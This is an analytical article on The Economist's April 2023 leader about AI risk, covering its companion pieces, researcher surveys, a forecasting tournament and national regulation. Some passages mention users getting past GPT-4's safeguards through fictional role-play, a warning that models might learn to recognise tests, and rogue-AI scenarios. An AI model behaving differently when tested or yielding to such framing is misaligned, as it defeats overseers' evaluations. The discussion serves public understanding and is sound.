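# The Economist's April 2023 leader "How to worry wisely about artificial intelligence"

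## What The Economist published in April 2023

*How to worry wisely about artificial intelligence* is an editorial on the risks of AI that The Economist, a London-based weekly newspaper, published online on 20 April 2023 and in the print issue of 22 April as "How to worry wisely about AI". The Economist argued that nobody should dismiss the possibility of AI causing human extinction, but that such scenarios rested on guesswork and a pause in development would be an over-reaction. It still wanted new rules for AI, for "more mundane reasons than saving humanity".

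"Leader" is the British newspaper term for an unsigned editorial that states the publication's own opinion. Almost nothing in The Economist's print edition carries a byline, but leaders have a special standing. The Economist says in a description of its editorial practices that journalists debate the leaders each week in meetings open to all editorial staff, and that anonymity lets many writers "speak with a collective voice". *Method to the madness*, a former staff member's notes from an in-house training session, gives the rule of thumb that "if pieces are stories, leaders are arguments". The notes also list the usual order of a leader: an observation, the news, the nub of the problem, some background, the arguments on both sides and a prescription. The April 2023 leader roughly follows this order. Leaders are about a page long, which helps explain why this one gives much of its evidence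 in single clauses or leaves it to other articles in the same issue.

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. It gained more than 100m users in its first two months, according to Anton Korinek, an economist who studies AI. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In March 2023 OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter (the "pause letter") calling on AI laboratories to stop training the most advanced systems for "at least six months" (quoted in Strain, 2023, *Kill the Chatbots?*). Elon Musk was among the signatories. The leader opens with three of the letter's questions, ending with "Should we risk loss of control of our civilisation?" The phrase in the leader's title comes from an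 earlier Economist leader, *Powerful computers will reshape humanity's future*, which included the line "the question is how to worry wisely".

### The leader's argument

The Economist began by explaining why AI had improved. A decade earlier, systems learned from examples that people had labelled by hand, such as pictures tagged with the names of the objects in them. LLMs need no such labels, so developers can train them on far more online text, "in effect" on the entire internet. As the models grew, they showed abilities that surprised their makers, such as solving logic puzzles and identifying films from plot summaries in emoji. This explanation is broadly right but imprecise about the amount of training text. According to *Large, creative AI models will transform lives and labour markets*, the first of three science pieces in the same issue, OpenAI cut 45 terabytes of web text down to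 570 gigabytes, a little over 1%, before training GPT-3 on it.

The Economist argued that new technology had so far created work to replace the work it destroyed, because machines do some tasks and not others, and demand rises for people who can do the rest. It said LLMs might break this pattern because they can summarise documents and write code, whereas earlier machines mostly replaced unskilled labour. It accepted that a sudden dislocation was possible but saw no sign of one so far. It cited no study or employment figure, and the historical pattern cannot settle the question it raised of whether LLMs could be different.

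The leader's longest argument is about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a catastrophe close to it. It cites a 2022 survey in which AI researchers disagreed widely about how likely such an outcome was. It then describes their fear that an advanced AI could make poisons or viruses, or persuade people to commit terrorist acts. The AI would not have to be malicious, since a capable system with slightly wrong goals could do great harm. Researchers worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend.

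The Economist wrote that "such scenarios should not be dismissed", but gave its reasons for discounting them. They involve "a huge amount of guesswork" and a leap from existing technology. Many of them assume that a future AI will have free access to energy, money and computing power, which are scarce now and could be denied to a rogue system. Experts tend to overstate the risks in their own area, compared with other forecasters. Musk, who was launching an AI company, had an interest in seeing competitors stop work.

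Of these reasons, only the remark about experts is backed by data, which came from a then-unpublished forecasting study described in another article in the issue. The complaint about guesswork is fair, but a low estimate of the risk is also a guess. On energy and money, the leader does not explain who would cut off a rogue system or how they would notice the problem in time. The remark about Musk is factually correct, but it concerns one signatory's motives and does not address the letter's reasoning. In its news summary for the week, The Economist (2023) reported Musk's plan for a rival to ChatGPT and described it as "somewhat contradicting" the call for a moratorium. The Economist also had a tie to the industry, which the leader does not mention. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, had joined The Economist's board in 2019, and a later newsletter, *How AI can revolutionise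 science*, still described Suleyman as "a member of our board". Nothing suggests that this affected the leader, and the company's rules protect its editors' independence. But commercial interest was a weak reason to discount anyone's warnings in a field where most experts worked for, or with, AI companies.

The Economist argued against a pause in two sentences, saying that heavy regulation or a pause "seems an over-reaction" and that a pause would also be "unenforceable". It gave no reasons for the second judgement, which is plausible but does not support the first. If the danger were large, the difficulty of enforcing a pause would not be a reason for calm, and governments would have to solve that problem.

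The Economist still supported regulation to address existing problems with bias, privacy and intellectual property. It sorted governments' responses into three approaches. Britain proposed a "light-touch" regime that would apply existing laws to AI without new rules or a new regulator, and America was doing something similar while asking the public what a rulebook might contain. The European Union's draft law set stricter duties for riskier uses and banned a few outright. Supporters of a third, stricter approach wanted governments to treat AI like medicines, with a dedicated regulator and approval before release. The leader gave China as a partial example and described its security reviews as already required, but The Economist's *Welcome to ChatCCP* (2023), an article in the same issue, reports that China's internet regulator had only proposed them, on 11 April.

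The Economist argued that if AI is as important as cars, planes and medicines, it will need new rules, just as they have their own, and it saw "good reason to believe that it is". It judged the EU's model "closest to the mark" but found its classification of uses overwrought. It preferred principles-based regulation, which sets aims and leaves open the details of how to meet them. Companies would have to disclose how they train, operate and monitor their systems, and allow inspections. Tighter measures could follow, including a dedicated regulator, which might later "seem appropriate", and treaties like those on nuclear weapons, "should plausible evidence emerge of existential risk". Governments could set up a research body modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, to watch for that evidence.

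This staged plan is the most original part of the leader, and it makes the dismissal of a pause less complacent than it first looks. The plan's weak point is its trigger, because The Economist did not explain what would count as plausible evidence of a risk that it said nobody had yet observed.

### The science section

The issue covered AI in several sections: the leader on page 7, an essay on page 15, the article on China on page 33, the report *How businesses are experimenting with ChatGPT-like services* (2023) on page 58, and the science section from page 65. None of these has a byline. In a companion podcast, The Economist's *How worrying is generative AI?*, Abby Bertics and Arjun Ramani explained the models and their risks, and Tom Standage, the deputy editor, discussed regulation. Their appearance suggests that they worked on the coverage, but it doesn't prove who wrote which article.

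The first science piece explains how an LLM processes a prompt. Software splits the text into tokens, which are common chunks of characters such as short words, word endings and punctuation marks. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Each token receives a position in a "meaning space", where words of similar meaning lie close together. A part of the model called the attention network then identifies which words in the prompt are relevant to which others, and the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It selects one, not always the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text. Training uses the same task. A program hides the end of a passage, the model predicts it, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers, or weights, based on the size of the error (the "loss"). The text already contains the right answer,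 so nobody has to label it.

The Economist described a large language model as "much more like an abacus than it is like a mind". Yet Jason Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, had counted 137 "emergent" abilities, which appear only when models pass a certain size. GPT-4 passed the American bar examination in the 90th percentile, while the slightly smaller GPT-3.5 failed it. The Economist inferred that harmful behaviour might also emerge only as models grow. It expected that growth to be limited. Training had cost an estimated $4.6m for GPT-3 and something like $100m for GPT-4, and a paper of October 2022 predicted that high-quality text would run out, probably before 2026. The leader does not use these limits, though they would have helped its case that a pause was unnecessary.

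Another science piece, *Large language models' ability to generate text also lets them plan and reason*, describes systems in which an LLM directs other software. HuggingGPT used ChatGPT to divide a user's request into tasks and pass them to specialised AI models. Google's PaLM-E controlled a robot that could fetch a bag of crisps from a drawer. Auto-GPT used GPT-4 to develop business ideas with the help of online resources. Nathan Benaich, an investor in AI, said the prospect of connecting LLMs to real-world devices had "the safety people freaking out". These examples cast doubt on the leader's confidence that people could withhold resources from a rogue AI, since developers were already giving models access to resources because it was useful. The article also quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who called LLMs in their current form "doomed" and "an off-ramp" from the road to more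 powerful AI, a view that, if right, would make the leader's "leap from today's technology" a long one.

### How the models could go wrong, and the proposed remedies

*How generative models could go wrong* (2023), the remaining science piece, is closest to the leader's subject. It starts with everyday harms that LLMs could amplify, such as misinformation, scams, emails that trick employees into installing malware, and cheating at school. Michael Klenk, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, replied in a letter (reproduced by TU Delft) that the article had missed what was new. He argued that influencing people effectively requires messages tailored to each person, and that generative AI removes the labour of writing them. He thought manipulation on that scale was a deeper problem than the easier spread of falsehoods.

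The article then illustrates the problem of alignment with Goethe's fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetches water until the room floods. In a modern version, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "paperclip maximiser" of 2003, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible covers the Earth in factories and exterminates humanity in the process. The thought experiment shows that a harmless instruction can have ruinous consequences if a powerful enough system takes it literally, but not that anyone will build such a system.

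Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI used several methods to make it safer, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people judge whether the model's answers are appropriate, and developers use those judgements to update the model so that harmful answers to similar prompts become less likely. But people disagree about what is appropriate. The method also made ChatGPT much better at conversation, which helped speed up the commercial race.

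In red-teaming, a practice from war-gaming, testers try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI worked on this with the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group. Users still found ways past GPT-4's safeguards, for example by telling the model that it was playing a role in a fictional world. Sam Bowman, of New York University and the AI company Anthropic, expected testing before release to get harder as systems improved. Holden Karnofsky, an adviser to the Alignment Research Center, told The Economist that models might learn to recognise when someone is testing them, in which case good results would prove little.

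"Constitutional AI" automates some of the supervision by having a second model check the main model's output against a written list of principles. Developers use the second model's criticisms to adjust the main model. This is faster than human labelling and may catch more problems, but people still have to write the principles. Bowman and others thought that safety might eventually require interpretability, a detailed understanding of how a model produces its outputs. Researchers had made progress on very small models by tracing which parts do what, much as neuroscientists study a living brain, but the method becomes exponentially harder as models grow.

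All four methods therefore had a known weakness in April 2023, and the article adds an economic problem. Some researchers compared AI companies to polluting factories, which profit from their product while society bears the damage. The leader uses the same point to explain why governments should fund safety research, because companies "lack incentives" to invest as much as society might wish.

### The essay and the guest article

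The longest companion piece, The Economist's *Browsers, the printing press, Freud and AI* (2023), is an essay on what AI might change if it does not end the world. It is unsigned, but Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a technology blogger who knew its main author, attributes it to Ludwig Siegele, the European business editor, working closely with Oliver Morton, the briefings editor. The essay begins with the history of the idea of human extinction, from the Enlightenment through geology, Darwin and the physics of heat death to nuclear weapons. It suggests that computers may have got their menacing reputation partly through "guilt by association" with the bomb. It says that "talk of existential risks seems rather absurd" when it is about GPT-4 and similar models.

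The Economist then offers three comparisons. The first is with the web browser, which separated the interface people use from the program behind it, and so changed both computing and the companies that dominated it. LLMs may remove the distinction between interface and program, because a model that can code could write a program whenever someone describes what it should do.

The printing press made information cheap and reading personal. A century after Gutenberg, Michel de Montaigne owned some 1,500 books and found in them a model for writing about himself. With an LLM, readers might ask questions of a whole library instead of reading its books. But the models produce plausible falsehoods as easily as facts, and the essay refers to Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library, which contains every possible book, so nobody can find the true ones.

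The third comparison is with psychoanalysis, which changed how people understood themselves. The essay describes a dispute between the linguist Emily Bender, who holds that LLMs repeat patterns of words without understanding, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google's parent company, who thinks their abilities are hard to distinguish from understanding. If Bender is right, much behaviour that seems distinctively human requires no understanding. Agüera y Arcas's view implies that researchers may have to look for hidden sources of a model's behaviour, as Freud looked for the unconscious.

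These comparisons are aids to imagination, and The Economist concedes that the history of printing is "at best partial, at worst misleading" as a guide. Even so, a later scholarly article, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, takes a similar approach, grouping the models with print, markets and bureaucracies as ways societies organise information.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, and Anka Reuel, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford, published the guest article on 18 April. It is signed, so it represents only their views. In *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, Marcus and Reuel (2023) were mainly concerned with unreliable systems and misinformation, and mentioned a risk to humanity itself as something on which "others speculate". They nevertheless wanted a global agency immediately, because they believed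 that early choices about a technology get locked in. The leader kept international treaties in reserve until evidence appeared.

### Disagreements within the issue

Although The Economist writes with a collective voice, it gave readers rather different advice in a single week. The essay finds existential risk absurd "in the specific context of GPT-4", while the leader declines to dismiss scenarios about more advanced future systems, and a reader could accept both. The essay is harder to reconcile with the first science piece, which discusses the same generation of models and concludes that their capabilities "have outrun their creators' understanding and control". The science piece also says that the spread of such models had made catastrophic risk "more imaginable".

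The leader conflicts most sharply with *How generative models could go wrong* over timing. That article ends with a 1960 warning from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals), that people's understanding of their machines must keep pace with the machines' performance. Wiener argued that humans act slowly, and that by the time a driver has taken in the danger and braked, the car may already have hit the wall. The Economist added that this view was "increasingly shared". By Wiener's reasoning, proof of the gravest danger may come too late to be useful, yet the leader recommends its strongest measures only once that kind of evidence exists.

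## Surveys, forecasts and arguments about extinction

The leader's case for discounting the risk of extinction rested on a survey of AI researchers, a forecasting tournament and a few arguments, each no longer than a sentence. Most of the figures are accurate, but they support weaker conclusions than those in the leader.

### The surveys of AI researchers

The survey figures come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts, an American research group, wrote to about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and received 738 responses, some incomplete. It told respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. Respondents then divided a probability of 100% among five possible long-run effects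 on humanity, ranging from "extremely good" (for example, a rapid rise in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

The Economist reported that 48% of the researchers gave the worst category at least a 10% chance, that 25% gave it zero and that the median answer was 5%. The median falls among the remaining 27%, who gave answers between zero and 10%. The mean was much higher, at 14%, because some people gave very large numbers. In AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), Katja Grace, who led the surveys, noted that 9% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 50% or more, up from 3% in 2016.

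The Economist left out the question's assumption that such machines would exist. A researcher who doubted they ever would could still have answered 10%, so these figures are not estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity. The figures also have no time limit.

"Extremely bad" is also vague, so AI Impacts asked smaller groups directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% for such an outcome from AI in general and 10% for one caused by people's inability to control AI, even though the first category includes the second and so cannot be less likely. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) that the groups numbered 149 and 162, so chance may explain the inconsistency. AI Impacts also suggested that a more specific story may seem more probable.

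Critics soon questioned the survey's reliability. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, looked into the popular claim that half of AI researchers saw a 10% chance of extinction, and said in April 2023 that she was unconvinced. One common worry is that 17% of those invited responded, and people who fear AI may have been more likely to do so. Grace replied to this and other objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitations did not mention risk, and AI Impacts paid people to take part. In the 2023 edition, respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else. This is the most persuasive part of the reply because these people had no obvious reason to seek out the survey.

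Grace also argued that hardly anyone dropped out partway. That was true in 2023, when 95% of respondents finished, but only 73% finished the 2022 survey that The Economist used.

The wording of a question can also greatly affect the answers. In a survey of American college graduates, the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues showed some respondents examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages. Grace doubted that this explained the researchers' answers, since somebody who meant 0.0001% would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. This seems right for most respondents, though it does not make the 5% estimate reliable.

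AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 with authors from six publication venues and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was again 5%. The mean fell to 9%, and the share of people who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, although public alarm had grown over the previous year. Respondents also expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, giving it an even chance of arriving by 2047 rather than 2060.

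The new survey met similar criticism. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that such surveys attract junior people with less email to answer. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to answers about extremely bad outcomes. They were more troubled that respondents expected machines to be able to outperform people at every task by 2047 but at every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, and described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

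These surveys are good evidence that serious worry was common among ordinary AI researchers, but they are not a reliable guide to the size of the risk. The Economist cited them mainly to say that experts were divided, which was fair.

### The forecasting tournament

The comparison between experts and other forecasters came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a strong track record of predicting events, and the others were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general.

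Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, explains that participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them over four stages. They could win prizes for giving good written reasons. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so for distant questions the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", in which each participant also predicted the forecasts of the other superforecasters and experts and scored better the closer those predictions were.

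The Economist printed the results before publication. It reported that the median AI expert put the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100 at 3.9%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The organisers defined such a catastrophe as one that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The published results give the same figure for superforecasters but 3% for experts, so 3.9% was presumably preliminary. The Economist's July 2023 article *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* used 3%, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*

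| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 559 AI researchers, 2022 | An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 5% |
| 2,704 AI researchers, 2023 | The same | 5% |
| 29 AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | 3% |
| 88 superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | The same | 0.38% |

The small number of AI experts matters more than the correction. Grace and colleagues cite a 95% confidence interval for the experts' median that runs from 0.49% to 10%, so the true gap between the groups could be much narrower or wider than tenfold. The experts were also an unusual group. Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that, according to the full report, 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism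 movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

### Whether experts overstate the risk

The Economist's science piece suggested that AI researchers "may even be overstating the long-term risks". The leader said more firmly that experts "tend to overstate the risks in their area, compared with other forecasters". But the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates doesn't show which group is wrong, and the superforecasters may have understated the risk.

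The science piece offered two reasons to doubt the experts: people may go into AI research because they already think it momentous, and experts have less practice than superforecasters at distinguishing between small probabilities. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) gave a third in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. The participants most worried about AI overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be, which suggests that they were somewhat out of touch with opposing views. Neither side changed its views much after four months of discussion in which participants could earn money for persuading others.

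The superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-term political and economic questions, and there is little evidence that their skill carries over to technology or to events decades away. They did better than the experts at reciprocal scoring, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. The two groups predicted the experts' answers equally well.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 of the tournament's short-range questions that now have answers. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI achieved on three standard tests of language models and the International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts gave 24.6%. Superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance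 at the Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%.

Over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the groups were about equally accurate. The people with the best short-range scores did not share any particular view of long-term risk. These results remove the main reason to defer to the superforecasters on extinction, though they don't show that the experts are right.

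Their mistake about the speed of progress may also have lowered their estimate of the danger. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully substitute for human labour. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median for 2200 was 3%. The experts' median for 2100 rose from 2% to 6%. The comparison is imperfect because the follow-up question did not specify AI as the cause. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together sceptics and people concerned about AI, and asked them about the chance of a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%, which suggests that much of the apparent disagreement over whether AI is dangerous was about when the harm would come.

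Even the lower estimate in The Economist, a 0.38% chance that nearly everyone dies, would be alarming for almost any other technology. With a population of eight billion, it amounts to about 30m expected deaths (8bn × 0.0038). At 3.9% the figure is about 310m, and at the published 3% it is 240m. These figures are averages over all possible outcomes, and almost all of each average comes from one outcome that probably won't happen.

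This calculation does not by itself justify a pause, which would also delay whatever good AI might do. But if a six-month pause removed one-hundredth of the danger that the superforecasters saw, it would save about 300,000 lives in expectation. An opponent would have to argue either that a pause would save fewer lives or that the delay would do greater harm, and the leader made neither argument. Despite their low estimate, the superforecasters rated extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the threats, they gave AI the largest share.

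### Guesswork, resources and motives

The Economist was right that every extinction scenario involves guesswork. Grace answers that policy cannot avoid guesswork, because any decision to hurry or restrain a technology depends on a guess about what it will do. In *Why Worry?* (June 2023), the editors of Asterisk, an American magazine, made a similar argument. They agreed that existing language models fell short of the hype, and no particular story of certain doom had convinced them. They were worried anyway, because the most reliable way to forecast technology is to extend current trends, and those trends pointed to AI that would match or exceed human abilities within their lifetimes.

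That is also the best reply to the complaint about a "leap from today's technology". The leap was long in April 2023, but it has since shortened faster than either group in the tournament expected.

The leader's most concrete argument was that people could deny a rogue AI the resources it needed. Teams in the tournament had debated a similar point. Some participants thought people would keep AI away from critical systems because the danger was obvious, while others thought people would hand control to it because it was so efficient.

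Computing power was already becoming less of a barrier for some purposes. The science piece reported that academics had built a language model called Alpaca on top of Meta's LLaMA for less than $600, and that Alpaca matched an older version of ChatGPT on individual tasks. That price excluded the cost of creating LLaMA, but adapting a capable model can be cheap once one is available. The leader's argument therefore works best for systems that still need a great deal of computing power.

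Even an AI with ample resources would find it hard to kill everyone. According to Hadshar, doubters in the tournament cited the extreme logistical difficulty, people's ability to defend themselves, and the millions who live in remote places, where an AI would gain little by killing them. Others answered that an AI might use biological or nuclear weapons or attack supply chains, and that it might need to succeed only once. The leader did not mention the logistics. They would have been a stronger argument than the scarcity of resources, because they remain a problem for an AI that has obtained money and computing power.

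The practical difficulty of killing everyone is less reassuring about disasters that fall short of extinction. Participants in the tournament also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts, each several times the group's estimate for extinction.

Elon Musk's commercial interest in a pause is little evidence of why other people worry about AI. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts found median estimates of at least 5% among researchers in both universities and industry, and most academics gain nothing when a company's rivals slow down. Asterisk's editors noted that critics also distrusted people who made their living from AI, because such people might exaggerate its power.

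### Two predictions about future models

The science piece in the same issue included Holden Karnofsky's warning that more capable models might learn to recognise tests. Testers could then no longer rely on a model's behaviour alone and would need a way to find out the real reasons for its choices.

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers whether users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's particular choice, and 61% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely. Their answers suggest that people would find it hard to tell if models were gaming tests, though they do not show that models will do so.

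The other claim concerned an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster. The Economist wrote that the most extreme risks seemed to require one. It cited the economist Matt Clancy, who had argued that only full automation of research would cause such an explosion, because if 90% or even 99% were automated, the remaining human work would limit the pace of progress.

If people must still do a fraction *s* of the work, and that part takes as long as before, research can go at most 1/*s* times as fast. Automating 90% of the work would therefore make research at most ten times faster, and automating 99% at most a hundred times. The real limits would be lower, since experiments and new chips also take time. But in its 2022 survey AI Impacts had defined the feedback loop as one that makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and the median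 researcher gave the argument for it about an even chance of being broadly correct. Clancy's point is a good objection to unlimited acceleration, but it is less reassuring about a speed-up that is merely too fast for governments to follow.

Fully automating research would require AI that can do whatever human researchers do, and forecasters have come to expect AI with such general abilities sooner. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 the median forecast on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, was for human-level or similarly transformative AI to arrive in 2039, and that by 2025 the median had moved to 2031.

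The tournament's superforecasters had been far more sceptical in 2022, when they gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence existed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The experts gave a 9% chance. Both groups were underestimating AI's progress on tests and in mathematics at the time, so both figures may be too low. The Metaculus date and the researchers' survey date of 2047 are both well before 2070, the year in the follow-up question that led the superforecasters to raise their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 to 1%.

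## Present harms and the rules the leader proposed

The Economist based its case for regulation on harms that were already observable. The leader gives little evidence of these harms, and the other articles in the issue document some of them much better than others.

### The harms named in the issue

The Economist's leader covered bias, privacy and intellectual property in a single clause. It gave slightly more space to unreliable chatbots. Microsoft's Bing Chat had suggested a journalist leave his wife, a law professor had accused ChatGPT of defamation, and large language models often produced errors or inventions that looked like facts.

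Marcus and Reuel explain the professor's complaint in their guest article. ChatGPT had falsely accused the professor of sexual harassment, apparently by connecting unrelated pieces of text. After an opinion article tried to correct the mistake, Bing Chat made a similar false claim and attributed it to *USA Today*, getting the newspaper's information backwards. This is some of the best evidence in the issue because readers could check it, though one case cannot show how often such errors happen.

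The evidence on intellectual property is also fairly concrete. Getty Images, a photography agency, had sued Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Some of the generator's pictures contained Getty's watermark, which suggested that Stability AI had used Getty's photographs without permission. The Economist said such evidence was harder to find in ChatGPT's text, although OpenAI had certainly trained it on copyrighted material. It expected OpenAI to rely on "fair use", an American rule that allows limited copying for "transformative" purposes.

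The same science piece's only evidence on bias is "one analysis", which it does not name, showing that certain social biases emerge when models become large. Marcus and Reuel describe a hypothetical employer who gives ChatGPT a job candidate's whole file and asks for a judgement, with no way to ensure that the answer is unbiased. The Economist had taken the subject more seriously in June 2022, when *Artificial intelligence's new frontier* warned that if a few companies or governments controlled the largest models, their training data could "further entrench the world's biases". Privacy has the least support. Marcus and Reuel note that Italy had banned ChatGPT, but not that the country's data-protection authority had acted over the handling of personal data.

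Most of the issue's claims about misinformation, scams and malware are predictions. The science piece on how models could go wrong calls a program that can imitate many styles "ideal" for all three. The essay quotes Renée DiResta, of the Stanford Internet Observatory, who expected the supply of disinformation to be infinite soon. Marcus and Reuel cite a warning about cybercrime from Europol, the EU's police agency, and experts' fears for the 2024 American election. None of these articles measures the harm. Marcus and Reuel wanted their proposed agency to begin by building tools to find out how much misinformation existed and how much of it came from AI, so they evidently thought nobody knew.

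The science piece gives some firmer examples of models in use. A court in Pakistan consulted GPT-4 before deciding on bail and printed the conversation in its judgment. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a system that searched the internet and wrote instructions for making ibuprofen, and The Economist pointed out that nothing limited such a program to beneficial drugs. Anecdotes like these are a weak basis for bans but a better one for compulsory disclosure, since regulators cannot learn how common a fault is if companies keep the records private.

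On jobs, The Economist saw "no sign" of a sudden dislocation, which was reasonable five months after ChatGPT's release. The evidence in 2026 is more worrying. A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, covered by Axios in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026), found that America had 1.5m fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, when the leader was published, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4m jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the report names AI as a possible cause. The decline began so early that it probably has other causes too. It is also slower than the dislocation The Economist had in mind, but it affects the white-collar work that the newspaper thought might be newly exposed.

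### How the national approaches differed

The approaches The Economist compared differ mainly in when governments step in. Britain's regulators would mostly deal with products already in use. The British government hoped that this light regulation would attract investment and make the country an "AI superpower". Marcus and Reuel objected that the plan split oversight among several agencies, and that a patchwork of national rules would suit neither the public nor the companies.

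The EU regulates AI systems according to their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk in the current law. The law bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk uses, which carry strict duties, include scoring exams, sorting job applications, deciding on loans and assisting in surgery. For limited-risk uses, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The law does not regulate uses with little or no risk. The leader listed remote biometrics among the banned uses, but the final ban covers only real-time identification by police in public places. Other remote identification counts as high-risk.

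China's plan for registration and security reviews before release came closest to regulating AI like medicines, but The Economist suspected that politics mattered more than safety, because the models' output had to reflect socialist values. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think-tank, argues that the rules that followed give China's government a veto over which AI products its citizens can use and what content those products may produce. Officials who can test models for dangerous abilities can also test them for unwelcome opinions, unless the law limits what they may test.

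The Economist preferred the EU's model but did not explain why it found the classification overwrought. A good argument for that complaint is that a large language model has no fixed use. The same model can write a poem and rank job applicants, so tiers based on use do not fit it well. The European Commission had drafted its proposal in 2021, before ChatGPT. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), legislators later added a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which the Act regulates according to their capabilities.

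The leader's alternative was a principles-based regime backed by compulsory disclosure and inspections. A principle such as "reduce serious risks" does not go out of date when the technology changes. Companies choose how to meet it and disclose what they chose, and inspectors check whether the account is true. The difficulty is deciding how much risk reduction is enough. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argues that the EU's chapter on general-purpose models has this problem. Companies must reduce systemic risks, but neither the Act nor the guidance on complying with it specifies by how much, by what means or how anyone will measure the result. Inspectors can enforce a principle only if somebody has decided what would break it, and the leader did not discuss who should decide.

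### Cars, planes and medicines

The Economist justified new rules by comparing AI with cars, planes and medicines, all of which governments control before they reach the public. A new medicine needs a regulator's approval, which in America the Food and Drug Administration grants after clinical trials show that the drug is safe and effective for a stated purpose. An aircraft design needs a type certificate from an aviation authority, and each aircraft built to it needs a certificate of airworthiness. In the EU and Britain, an official body must approve a new type of car before the manufacturer can sell it. American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and the regulator tests cars afterwards and can order recalls.

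Each industry also has a dedicated regulator. If AI is as important as medicines and needs rules "like them", the obvious inference is that it needs a regulator now and, for the riskiest products, approval before release. The leader did not explain why it stopped short of this.

The history of American drug regulation partly supports the leader's approach. America passed its first general drug law in 1906, but companies did not have to show that a medicine was safe before selling it until 1938, after a toxic preparation called Elixir Sulfanilamide had killed more than 100 people. They did not have to prove that drugs worked until 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. The rules for medicines developed in stages, as The Economist wanted for AI, but it took deaths to bring about the later ones. That is an uncomfortable precedent for a plan that postpones its strictest measures until evidence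 of danger appears.

AI is also harder to approve and to recall than these products. A drug trial tests one substance for a particular condition, whereas nobody can list everything that people will do with a chatbot. Marcus and Reuel borrow the medical term "off-label" for uses that the maker did not plan. Such uses are a reason to doubt that testing before release would catch every problem. A regulator can recall a car, but once a company has published a model's weights, as the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek did in January 2025, nobody can withdraw all the copies. That is a reason to test models before release anyway, at least when the developer plans to publish the weights.

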